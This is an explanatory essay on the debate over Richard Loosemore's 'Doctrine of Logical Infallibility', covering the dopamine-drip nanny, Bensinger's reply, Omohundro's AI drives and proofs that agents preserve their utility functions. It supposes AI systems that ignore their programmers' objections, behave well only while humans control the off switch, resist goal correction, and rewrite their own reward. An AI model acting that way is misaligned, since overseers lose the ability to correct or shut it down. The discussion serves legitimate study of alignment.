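# The charge that AI risk arguments assume AIs treat their goal code as logically infallible

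## The charge and the ideas it depends on

In 2014 Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, introduced the term "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" for an assumption he found in several well-known stories of AI disaster. In these stories, people build a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making humans happy, and the machine achieves the goal in a way nobody wanted. Loosemore argued that the stories work only if the machine acts on its own planner's output even though it understands massive evidence that the output is a mistake.

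Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, put the point as a conversation. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, has concluded that the way to maximize human happiness is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Its programmers object, reminding it that its reasoning engine can make errors and that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. They tell it that the drip plan is the result of such an error. The machine replies "I don't care" and goes ahead.

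Loosemore argued that no such machine could exist, because a system clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning is fallible and could not combine that knowledge with a built-in rule to act as if it were infallible. He concluded that the stories describe an incoherent machine and dismissed them as extremely implausible.

Defenders of the stories answer that the machine need not believe it is infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argues that the machine would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs. It would still carry on, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

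### What a system pursues and what it believes

Both sides start from the gap between a system's goal code and its designers' intent. The goal code is the part of the system that determines what it pursues, whether programmers wrote it by hand or a training process produced it. The designers' intent is what the people who built the system wanted it to do. The two can differ even when the system has no fault, because it runs on the goal code and has no automatic access to the intent.

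*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay from LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which steers events towards futures that score well on a function. As a safeguard, every function includes a huge negative value for any future in which the user presses a "Regret Button". In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. Nobody wanted that result, but a future with a dead user and an unpressed button scores very high. Although the device's designers meant the button to stand for the user's regret, the function includes only the button press.

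A second pair of terms is "terminal goal" and "instrumental goal". An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a terminal one. For someone who wants to see the sea, getting a train ticket is an instrumental goal, which they will drop without regret if a friend offers a lift.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and a leading defender of the disaster arguments, put two claims about ends and means to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) published them with his answers. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve any compact goal, and that reasoning can find the means to any chosen end. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different terminal goals lead to similar and often harmful instrumental goals. Yudkowsky's example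 is a machine that makes paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer paperclips.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge. Loosemore can also accept that AIs are not automatically nice and still make his charge. He insisted that critics of the stories need not mention human values or morality, because they object to a contradiction inside the machine.

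The model of an agent behind most of this discussion is the expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent has a set of possible actions, beliefs about what each action would lead to, and a fixed scoring function. For every action *a* it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that action *a* will lead to outcome *o*. U(*o*) is the score, or utility, of that outcome. In words, the agent multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total.

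As an example with invented numbers, suppose the nanny's U measures only the amount of pleasure in the world. A programme of better housing and medicine is certain to bring 60 units. The dopamine drip has a 0.8 probability of bringing 100 units and otherwise brings none, so the nanny chooses the drip because its expected utility is higher, at 80.

Now the programmers protest, and the machine becomes nearly certain that they never meant anything like this. Its beliefs have changed, but no outcome's score depends on what the programmers meant, so the drip still scores 80 and the housing 60.

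If the programmers also say they will cut the power, the calculation changes. Suppose the threat halves the drip's chance of success, to 0.4. Its expected utility drops to 40, and the machine chooses housing instead. It does so only for an instrumental reason, and the drip will have the higher expected utility again once the programmers lose control of the switch.

A different machine might have a U that gives a very low score to any outcome the programmers would reject. The protest alone would be enough to make that machine decide against the drip. The two machines differ only in U, so the second need not be smarter than the first or know anything the first doesn't.

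In this model, evidence changes P but not U. When writers in this dispute say that a machine knows something and "doesn't care", they mean that the machine believes the fact but gives it no weight in its scoring.

Loosemore's own description of his opponents' machine fits the formula only in part. In his account the machine has an expected-utility function, but it also has goal statements, written in the same form as its statements about the world, and machinery that breaks each statement down into subgoals. This addition matters. A statement such as "maximize human happiness" leaves the machine to work out what the words cover, and it can get that wrong, just as it can get wrong the distance to the moon. Evidence about what the programmers meant is then evidence about what the statement means. A scoring function has no such step: the drip scores 100 or it does not, and there are no words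 to misread. Much of the talking past each other in this dispute comes from one side picturing a sentence and the other a function. (Loosemore also denied that future minds need have this architecture at all.)

### The dispute from 2003 to 2015

The dispute began more than ten years before the label appeared. In May 2003, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky attacked a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted machines to value human happiness as they recognized it in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that a machine could satisfy this value by manufacturing vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

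Hibbard (2003) replied the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and acts on long-term predictions from it, and that such a model would equate human happiness with family life, food and shelter, freedom and meaningful work. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother begins with warmth and milk and grows richer as the baby learns more about her. On this view, learning can develop the goal itself as well as the means to it, whereas the formula above treats the goal as fixed.

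The better-known exchange took place in June 2006. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, he used a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of a technical failure, arguing that a machine with Hibbard's values might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. On 5 June, Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any person and would not mistake tiny smiley faces for them.

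Yudkowsky (2006) replied under the same heading on 6 June that such a result looks foolish only when compared with the programmers' mental picture of what they wanted. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it does not receive the code as a document that it can review and return.

Yudkowsky wrote again on 12 June. The last message in the list on Hibbard's website is one Hibbard sent on 15 June. In *Reply to AIRisk*, posted there, Hibbard (2006) put his objection in the form that later critics took up. He wrote that Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. The chapter appeared in 2008, and Yudkowsky later returned in *Magical Categories* to what he called Hibbard's "indignant reply".

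The dopamine drip example entered the dispute through "Moral Machines", an article the psychologist Gary Marcus published on the *New Yorker* website in November 2012. He warned that an all-powerful computer with the task of maximizing human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore replied that year in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He argued that a machine that could not tell the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting everyone on a drip would be just as confused about the rest of the world, and so would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

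Rob Bensinger answered in a 2013 LessWrong essay whose title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", is a fair summary of his reply. Loosemore complained that he had never made the claim Bensinger was arguing against.

Loosemore gave the charge its lasting form in a paper for a 2014 spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One section of the paper covers the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A longer version appeared on the IEET website in July 2014, and a further revision was on LessWrong by mid-May 2015.

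Loosemore softened one prediction between the first version and the last. In 2014 he expected a machine with this flaw to "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe". In the 2015 text, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he expected it to become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

He also gave the machine a longer answer. In the symposium paper it tells its programmers only "I don't care". In the later text it adds "because I have come to a conclusion", and declares its conclusions correct by virtue of the Doctrine. Bensinger could have accepted the short answer as a description of his genie, whose goal code gives the programmers' wishes no weight. The longer answer attributes the same behaviour to the machine's belief that it is right, a belief that defenders of the stories say it does not need to act this way.

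The subject of the argument had also shifted over these years. Hibbard in 2006 and Loosemore in 2012 asked whether a superintelligent machine could fail to tell what people wanted from what its goal code rewarded. Bensinger granted that it would know the difference, and Loosemore's 2014 paper depends on its knowing, since the contradiction he alleges arises only in a machine that understands the evidence against its plan. Both sides therefore agree that the machine would see the mismatch, but they disagree about what would happen next. People, robots in formal models and the language models now in use can face a similar mismatch, which raises the same question of what in an agent would make it change course once it has noticed.

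## Loosemore's case of the nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore built his nanny from two machines that other writers had imagined. The drip came from Marcus's *New Yorker* article, where Marcus warned that almost any easy way of giving a machine morals leads back to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the old story in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. The goal came from the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser imagined a superintelligence with the task of maximizing human happiness. He suggested that it might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build and maintain a world that suits the brains they already have. Loosemore combined the two machines by presuming that the jars would contain dopamine.

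Loosemore's merged example replaces pleasure with happiness. Marcus's computer maximizes human pleasure, and a permanent supply of dopamine might be a fair way to do that. Loosemore describes the same machine as trying to make people happy, and a dopamine drip is a much stranger way to do that. The change makes it more natural to think that the machine has misunderstood something.

The two passages may also have a common origin. According to a LessWrong post, *[LINK] “Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, Marcus's sentence about the Sorcerer's Apprentice linked to a chapter on the Singularity Institute's website that was due to appear in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Judging by the file's name, the chapter was a draft of *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), which Loosemore also quotes. Loosemore seems to have been right when he complained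 that the ideas behind these scenarios "only cite each other for support".

The wording of the jars passage also matters to Loosemore's first objection. He quoted it as describing a machine with "motivations of benevolence towards humanity", but the FAQ now has "superficially benevolent motivations". He objected that a machine cannot be clever enough to be unstoppable and also believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He pointed out that people would think anyone who proposed bottling the human race for its own happiness was insane, yet his opponents considered the same proposal from a machine consistent with superintelligence. The machine does seem to hold a mad belief about benevolence under the older wording, but under the newer one it need not hold any belief about benevolence at all. When a reader of the 2015 post accused him of equivocating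 on the word, Loosemore refused to engage. He had already told another reader that he meant benevolence in the ordinary human sense, and that the essay examined the gap between this sense and the machine's code.

Loosemore also limited his argument to machines whose designers try to give them empathy. Designers who never try, he wrote, are like engineers who build a bridge without trying to make it hold a person's weight, and the result is of no interest. He was attacking the claim, made in these scenarios, that disaster will follow even when the designers do their best.

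### The argument step by step

Loosemore did not number his premises. In order, they run as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. When people protest against the drip, the machine receives and understands massive evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong this time.
3. In the scenario, the machine goes ahead anyway.
4. It therefore acts as if its conclusions were infallible while knowing that they are fallible.
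5. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate that conflict.
6. So the machine in the scenario could not exist.

Loosemore gave five reasons why the machine must know that it is fallible. Many of its abstract terms have no clear reference in the world, so if it reaches a conclusion about "infelicity", it may not be able to identify a case of it with certainty. New information can overturn what it now takes to be true. The probabilities it works with can be wrong in many ways. Its builders may keep revising the techniques behind its reasoning engine, and an update can have unexpected effects, especially on long or very abstract chains of reasoning. Finally, its limited resources force it to cut searches short, so a conclusion can depend on exactly when it stopped. Only a machine with infinite resources and access to every possible universe could escape these limits, and Loosemore set that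 possibility aside as fantasy.

In the comments under the 2015 post, Loosemore listed some of the evidence the machine would face, and said he could go on adding to the list for days. People would scream, which any knowledgeable system would take as a sign of extreme unhappiness, and beg it to stop. They would patiently explain that happiness makes sense only in relation to everything else people want, and that the drip leaves most of this out.

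An example with invented numbers illustrates how much such evidence could matter. Suppose the nanny starts out 95 per cent sure that the drip would achieve its goal, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that protests on this scale are a hundred times more likely if the plan would fail than if it would succeed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds fall to 19 to 100, so the nanny should now give the plan only about a 16 per cent chance of achieving its goal.

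Loosemore's nanny behaves as if the figure were still 95. He traced this to a type of design that he called Canonical Logical AI and attributed to his opponents. Such a system stores its knowledge in atoms that each stand for something in the world, joins them into statements with degrees of truth, and derives further statements from these by fixed rules. Loosemore allowed that it can reach uncertain conclusions. But he objected that once it has a conclusion, with or without a probability attached, nothing in the wider context can make it check whether its reasoning engine has gone wrong. In the longer version on the IEET website, he added that real AI developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time, so this rigidity exists only in speculation about future machines.

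Most of the argument's weight rests on the claim that no coherent system could tolerate the conflict. In the symposium paper Loosemore supported it mainly by saying that the alternative "beggars belief". The IEET version offers a reason: as beginning AI students learn, irrationality spreads through any logical system built on a massive contradiction. This is a real feature of classical logic, in which any statement at all follows from a statement and its negation. But Loosemore summed up the machine's predicament as "I know I am fallible" together with "I must behave as if I am infallible". That is a belief paired with an instruction, and the two do not contradict each other in the logician's sense. A navigator with orders to steer by a compass that she knows to be faulty has been given a bad order, but her beliefs are consistent. For the machine's knowledge to change its conduct, something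 else in the machine has to object to the order. (Loosemore had a separate, empirical argument that so faulty a machine would never have become superintelligent.)

The meaning of "intelligent" is also in dispute. Muehlhauser's FAQ adopts a definition by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A nanny that puts the whole human race on a drip does well by that measure. Muehlhauser and Helm preferred the term "machine superoptimizer", because people associate intelligence with other good qualities, and skill at achieving goals does not guarantee modesty or honesty. Loosemore dismissed Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition as a sleight of hand. He argued that any account of intelligence should begin with what seven billion human beings already do. He may be right about the ordinary use of the word, but a machine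 that could overpower everyone would be just as dangerous if it did not count as intelligent.

### A definition in five parts

Some readers of the 2015 post objected that nobody at MIRI expected a machine to believe itself infallible. Loosemore answered in the comments by dividing his definition into five parts:

1. The machine decides on a plan, such as the drip.
2. It knows of massive, converging evidence that the plan is inconsistent with the goal statement that was meant to justify it.
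3. An inconsistency on this scale would normally be grounds for thinking that the mechanism behind the plan had failed. A properly built system would stop and ask for debugging.
4. The machine understands the limits of its own design, so it knows that such a failure may well have happened.
5. It does not stop. It insists that "human happiness" means whatever came out of its reasoning engine, and it carries out the plan.

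By this definition, a machine follows the Doctrine if it does what part 5 describes in the circumstances set out in the other four parts. Loosemore wrote that he did not know why a machine would behave like this, since he was not the one proposing it. The label means only that something in the machine makes it give its planner priority over the evidence.

The post had made a stronger claim, that the machine cannot consider that its reasoning might have led it astray. One reader pointed out that doing something foolish because you think it is correct differs from seeing that it is foolish and being compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore replied that he had been trying to describe a machine that is compelled, and he blamed the confusion on the people who had proposed such machines without thinking them through. He also agreed that MIRI does not attribute the danger to machines that believe themselves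 infallible.

If the Doctrine is a label for behaviour, it is easy to find in the work of Loosemore's opponents, who do describe machines that understand the protests and carry on. But the contradiction is then harder to find, because a machine that carries out a plan it knows nobody wanted may still have consistent beliefs. Loosemore's appeal to logic works best if the Doctrine describes a belief, since a machine that believes itself infallible and also knows that it makes mistakes has inconsistent beliefs. Part 5 keeps a trace of that belief in the machine's insistence about what "human happiness" means.

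### The passages Loosemore cited

Loosemore's main exhibit is a thought experiment by Muehlhauser and Helm in which an unstoppable genie tells the reader that it will return in fifty years. The reader must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If the reader has none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone gives it. Given the theory that only pleasure matters, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it.

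They expect trouble from the genie because of two properties. "Superpower" means it can reshape reality by methods nobody expects. "Literalness" means it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and so acts in ways that violate common sense. In the symposium paper, Loosemore wrote that Literalness "looks like" a clear statement of the Doctrine. By July 2014, he had changed "looks like" to "is" in the version on the IEET website.

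The passage is good evidence for the Doctrine if the Doctrine is a label for conduct. The genie will enforce its moral code until the end of time, and no protest would change that. Muehlhauser and Helm also say that their superoptimizer's power gives no reason to expect it to respond to moral argument, or to decide one day that it has made enough paperclips and change its goal. But Literalness concerns what the genie accepts as an instruction, and nothing in the passage implies that the genie is certain of its own reasoning. According to MIRI's FAQ entry under the same heading, a superintelligent machine will make decisions based on the mechanisms it has, "not the hopes its designers had in mind". A machine could fit that description and still doubt every conclusion it reached.

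Muehlhauser and Helm also stipulate that the genie is literal. They wanted to show that no moral theory yet devised is fit to be enforced across the universe, and a genie that used its own good sense would have spoiled the test. They then claim that a real superoptimizer would resemble the genie, because common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind might lack. Loosemore took them to mean that the machine has a greater common sense, which people are not clever enough to appreciate, but they wrote that it may have no common sense of the human kind at all.

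Loosemore's other main example is the work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Loosemore nicknamed Omohundro's machine the Gobbling Psychopath. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to resist being turned off, copy themselves onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Loosemore's paraphrase omits that condition and says that every AI turns into a psychopath however well people design it. Loosemore argued that only the Doctrine could make a machine so single-minded.

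Omohundro (2009) gave a different explanation in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, with beliefs that it revises by Bayes' rule. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A machine that could examine its own design would look for such weaknesses and remove them. It would also protect its utility function, because adopting a different one is not the best way to maximize the current one. The machine would therefore keep its beliefs open to correction and be rigid only about its goals. Loosemore's opponents centred their reply on this distinction.

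In a 2015 comment, Loosemore reported that he had talked to Omohundro at the meeting where he presented his paper, and that Omohundro had readily accepted that the Doctrine was implicit in all the types of AI he and the others were discussing. This is hearsay, which Loosemore offered while defending the paper. Even if his account is accurate, what it shows depends on how he put the question. Omohundro could have accepted the label for a machine that keeps its goal whatever people tell it, while rejecting the idea of a machine that thinks it cannot be wrong.

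### Why the argument leaves human values out

Defenders of the scenarios often accuse their critics of anthropomorphism, of expecting a clever machine to think like a person or share human morals. Loosemore answered that, whatever the machine values, it pursues its plan despite knowing that it is prone to errors and having overwhelming evidence of one. He objected to this, not to the machine's morals. The objection would also apply to a paperclip machine that kept a factory running after every instrument showed that no paperclips were coming out.

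The nanny's case is like this only if the protests are evidence that the plan would fail to achieve the machine's goal. In the example above, the probability fell from 95 to 16 per cent because protests were assumed to be much more likely if the plan would fail. That assumption is reasonable if the goal is a statement about happiness, since people who scream and beg are not happy. The machine's own goal then gives it a reason to reconsider, and Loosemore needs no premise about human values.

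Now suppose that the goal code measures only a pattern of brain activity. Muehlhauser and Helm describe such a machine, whose designers have specified pleasure in terms of the brain regions that produce it. They suggest that it might restructure people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground gives them as much pleasure as possible. People would protest just as loudly whether or not the drip was going to produce the required pattern, so their protests leave the odds at 19 to 1. The machine learns only that people dislike the plan. To treat that as an error, it would have to give some weight to what people want. Giving weight to what people want need not be a moral value, but it is a value, and the machine does not acquire it by knowing that it is fallible.

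Loosemore's programmers treat a design error as a reasoning error when they tell the nanny that a design flaw contrary to their intentions is the "perfect example" of faulty reasoning.

### The machine that repairs itself

Loosemore drew an optimistic forecast from the contradiction. In the 2014 paper, the machine recognizes the conflict in its own design, decides to neutralize the Doctrine and looks for a new design that considers as much context as possible. It turns itself into a system that works by satisfying many weak constraints, as he believed the human mind does. It also puts the code that checks its plans against the programmers' intentions in the most secure place it can. He concluded that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a Maverick Nanny.

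In the July 2014 IEET version, Loosemore included a role for human developers. When they come close to building a human-level AI of the logical type, he predicts, they will ask it to help redesign itself. Long before it has access to any dopamine, it will point out that its reasoning engine is unstable and recommend a change, because it predicts that the instability will otherwise grow. Human values will play no part in that recommendation. Safety will be a side effect of the change, since every plan will then need final approval from the checking code.

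These forecasts are hard to reconcile with others in the same texts. Loosemore also expected the machine to "blow a logical fuse" on its first day, and elsewhere he wrote that the contradiction would paralyse it before it could become a threat, in which case it could not redesign itself. All these outcomes would be harmless, but the contradiction alone is enough for a breakdown, while self-repair also requires the machine to reason well, prefer stability to instability, and be willing to change the rule that stops it questioning its conclusions. The 2014 paper describes a machine with this flaw as unable to consider that its reasoning engine has failed, so it is hard to see how it could report the failure to its developers.

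Omohundro also began with a machine that inspects its own design and repairs it, but he predicted nearly the opposite result. He expected almost every sufficiently powerful system, whether built with neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, to converge on the design of an expected-utility maximizer, which would then protect its utility function. He allowed three exceptions, including a machine that adds a preference for retribution to its utility function to deter an opponent, but none involves a machine that finds out its makers wanted something else.

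Omohundro and Loosemore disagreed about what such a machine would count as a defect. Omohundro thought it would be whatever makes the machine worse at achieving its present goals, while Loosemore thought it would be the machine's failure to let context overrule its planner. Loosemore counted "precisely zero" systems of the logical type at or near human level, and used this to criticise anyone who called their behaviour inevitable. The lack of examples also weakens his own forecast of what such a system would do when it discovered its flaw.

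## The reply that the nanny knows but does not care

Bensinger's 2013 essay opens with a parody of the reasoning he found in Loosemore's 2012 essay. He summons a superintelligence, tells it to fulfil his values, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, he reasons, because then it would not be a superintelligence. It can't hate him either, since nobody built it to. The disaster therefore seems impossible, and he concludes that the world is safe. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the machine understood the wish and gave it no weight.

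Bensinger agrees with Loosemore about nearly everything the machine would know. A superintelligent genie should understand a wish better than the person who makes it, and could even simulate its programmers well enough to know that they would regret the code they wrote. But this is knowledge about what people value, and the machine treats it like its knowledge of chemistry. The essay's title can obscure that the genie carries out its goal code exactly and disregards only its knowledge that its makers wanted something else.

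### Telling the machine to do what people mean

If the machine is going to understand people so well, an obvious remedy is for its makers to tell it to make paperclips in the way they mean and let it work out what that is. Bensinger lists seven problems with this idea, most of them about how hard it would be to carry out. For example, meaning may be thousands of separate problems rather than one, and a program that fully understands "be friendly" may be at least as hard to write as a friendly program. These objections look weaker than they did in 2013, because language models have since learned to handle ordinary sentences without anyone first solving the problem of meaning in general.

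The objection that has lasted better is about the order of events. In Bensinger's scenario, programmers write a fairly simple program, the seed, which then improves itself into a superintelligence. They have to write the seed's goal code when neither they nor the seed understands human values well. By the time the AI could write that code properly, it is already running on the old code and has no reason to want to replace it.

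Programmers might try to avoid this by telling the seed AI to drop its first values once it is smart enough to understand better ones. Bensinger answers that somebody has to write this instruction as code too, including a test of which values count as better. The mature AI will apply that test as written, mistakes included.

One reader of Loosemore's 2015 post suggested that people first build a superintelligent AI and let it make a detailed model of the world, then find the part of the model that corresponds to what they want, and only then tell the AI to pursue it. This would solve the timing problem, but only if the AI can build the model without wanting to act on it, or if its makers can keep it in a box until they are ready. The reader suspected that the box might be the easier job, because a box works if any one of its barriers holds, whereas a set of values fails if any part of it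 is wrong.

Bensinger also thought that machines with the wrong goals were likely to arrive first, for three reasons. Far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it safe. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, while friendliness is useful for hardly any, so a machine with a slightly faulty design is more likely to keep its intelligence than its friendliness. And programmers can improve intelligence in small steps, using real-world results to check whether each step worked, while a half-good machine that edits its own morals is at least as likely to make them worse as better.

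These reasons concern incentives and ease, and people can reasonably dispute them. A later commenter on LessWrong complained that the essay assumes a hand-written utility function, and that "doesn't care" should have been "might not care". The complaint is fair as a point about how likely the disaster is. But Loosemore claimed that the machine in the stories could not exist, and showing that such a machine might not care is enough to answer that claim.

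### What Furcas adds

Furcas, the LessWrong user who wrote *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* as a comment on the 2015 post, applied the reply to the nanny. Furcas called the Doctrine "completely crazy" and denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it. (Omohundro probably didn't either, Furcas thought, but Furcas had not read all of his work.)

Furcas describes a nanny that knows it is fallible and does its best anyway, unlike Loosemore's nanny, which declares its conclusions correct. Furcas concluded from this that making AI safe is mostly a matter of choosing the right goals, encoding them correctly, and designing the machine so that it won't want to change them for worse ones once it can.

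One observation Furcas mentions does bear on the nanny's goal. People are very unhappy for a few seconds before the drip makes them happy until the end of the universe. A machine whose goal is human happiness has to count those seconds against the plan, but they carry little weight. Even if the misery lasts a minute and the bliss lasts only fifty years, there are about 26 million good minutes for each bad one, so the machine can treat every scream as real unhappiness and still go ahead.

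The patient explanations on Loosemore's list are evidence about what the word "happiness" means, and no number of blissful minutes outweighs them. Whether they change what the machine does depends on whether its goal is to bring about whatever that word means.

### B001 and B002

Another reader of the 2015 post had asked the question without any such word. Suppose programmers write code to maximize benevolence "as defined by the predicate B001", where B001 is the test in the code. The programmers wanted a different test, B002, and the machine comes to realize this. The reader asked why a machine programmed to maximize B001 would then modify itself to maximize B002.

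A few invented numbers make the answer easy to check. Suppose the machine has two options that score as follows on each test.

| Option | Score on B001 | Score on B002 |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine drip | 100 | −100 |
| Ordinary flourishing | 60 | 80 |

Suppose also that the machine thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that its makers meant B002 and a 1 per cent chance that they meant B001.

If the nanny's goal code makes it maximize B001, it compares 100 with 60 and picks the drip. It does not use the 99 per cent figure in this calculation, so raising that figure to 100 would not change its choice.

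Now take a machine with the same beliefs whose goal code tells it to maximize whatever its makers meant. Call it the intent machine. It has to weigh each option by the chance that each test is the one they had in mind:

Drip: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98

Flourishing: 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.8

The intent machine picks flourishing by a wide margin, and would do so even if it had serious doubts about what its makers wanted, because flourishing has the higher expected score once the probability of B002 passes about 18 per cent. This calculation assumes that the two tests use the same scale, which the builders of a real machine could not take for granted. The intent machine has to learn what its makers wanted from evidence, and the evidence changes what it does because its goal code makes its choice depend on what they wanted. Some later AI designs work on this principle.

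Loosemore replied to the reader but did not answer the question. He called it the standard line, said his paper had already shown that line to be incoherent, and objected that the reader was cutting off the discussion by defining benevolence as whatever the code contained. He had some reason to complain, since his machine has a goal statement to interpret and B001 leaves nothing to interpret. But he still needs an answer, because his prediction that the machine will repair itself depends on one.

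A different reader, answering on his behalf, asked why the machine's drive to seek the truth, which it would probably have, wouldn't lead it to care about actual benevolence. In the example, that drive would make the machine investigate what its makers meant, and might raise its confidence from 99 per cent to 99.9, but it would not give B002 any weight in the choice between the drip and flourishing. As someone in Furcas's thread pointed out, the machine would need a higher-priority goal of getting rid of false goals. It's also hard to see what a false goal would be. "My makers meant B001" is false, but the machine has already stopped believing it. B001 itself is a way of scoring outcomes and contains no claim that could be false.

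### Why the machine would keep B001

The B001 machine could also rewrite itself to pursue B002. Its future self would then score the drip at −100 and flourishing at 80, and bring about flourishing. But the machine has to decide before the rewrite, while it still uses B001, which scores flourishing at 60 and the drip at 100. It expects to get the drip if it leaves its code alone, so it rejects the rewrite for the same reason it rejected flourishing.

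This is a small case of Omohundro's argument that an AI will protect its utility function. Omohundro illustrated it with an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave this agent the goal of burning books, it would then work against everything it now wants. He thought a machine would want to make other changes to itself, and would try to get around any barrier its makers put in the way. A change of goal is different because it would direct all the machine's future efforts, including any improvements, toward a different goal.

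Omohundro allowed two exceptions besides the preference for retribution. A machine might have a utility function that refers to its own contents, such as one that counts the time for which the stored function is zero. A machine short of storage might also delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. Neither exception would lead the machine from B001 to B002.

Hibbard, one of Yudkowsky's critics, proved much the same point that Omohundro had argued informally. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) shows that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will choose not to. In the rest of the paper, he keeps part of the view he had defended in the smiley-face dispute. He proposes that an agent should calculate utility from a model of the world that it learns for itself. Its designers would supply specifications, such as descriptions or images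 of people, and the agent would match them to what it finds. Such an agent can get much better at recognizing the things its goal refers to. But its designers have to write the specifications at the start, and the agent could learn more about people without learning that a specification was a bad one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set out to find where the argument fails. In one of their models, an agent makes two choices at every step: what to do in the world, and which utility function to have from the next step onwards. It can therefore change its goals at any time and at no cost. It tries to maximize a discounted total,

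*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

where *u*₁ is the score at the first step, *u*₂ the score at the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

The result requires the agent to foresee the consequences of changing itself and to judge them by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal way for such an agent to behave leaves its conduct essentially unmodified, though it may still rewrite itself to run faster. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal way of behaving leaves the agent unmodified, so an agent could still choose another.

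The argument can fail if either condition is missing. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. An agent that judged future outcomes by the utility function it would have at that time would type the command, and afterwards would care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back. So some agents do give up their original goals, but this gives little reason to hope that the nanny will correct itself, because such an agent drifts towards whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. In the earlier example, it would pass over B002, where the best available score is 80, for a function that gave it 100 for doing nothing.

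The B001 machine would make some of the self-repairs that Loosemore predicted. It has reason to find errors in its own reasoning, because they lower its B001 score. If weak-constraint methods produced better plans, it might well adopt them. But giving the checking code the final say, as Loosemore also expected, would lower its score from 100 to 60 without making its reasoning more accurate.

Loosemore had called such a redesign the "best way" for the machine to neutralize the Doctrine. A reader who commented on the 2015 post asked what goal the redesign would be best for. If the machine has a fixed top-level goal, the best design is the one that best serves that goal. The result would be a weak-constraint system that, in the reader's words, "reconfigures the universe to satisfy the original goal".

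The same reader argued more generally that an agent that changes a goal because of some evidence either has a reason for the change or doesn't. If it does, the reason must rest on a higher goal, and the same question arises about that goal. Either the agent reaches a goal that it never changes, or the explanation never ends. If it has no such reason, it needs some other standard for choosing goals, and the reader could not think of a useful one.

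All of this applies to agents with an explicit utility function. The proofs have little bearing on a mind without one, which is how Loosemore saw the human mind. Omohundro claimed that every powerful system will end up with such a function, but that claim is much less secure than the proofs. He also allowed that the first advanced systems might have goals buried in a complicated algorithm, and he expected such a system to work out exactly what its present goals are before changing anything else. If its goals are muddled enough, several precise versions might fit them equally well, and the argument for protecting present goals doesn't determine which one the system would choose. It could conceivably choose the version closest to what its makers wanted, provided that something in its existing goals already favors that version.

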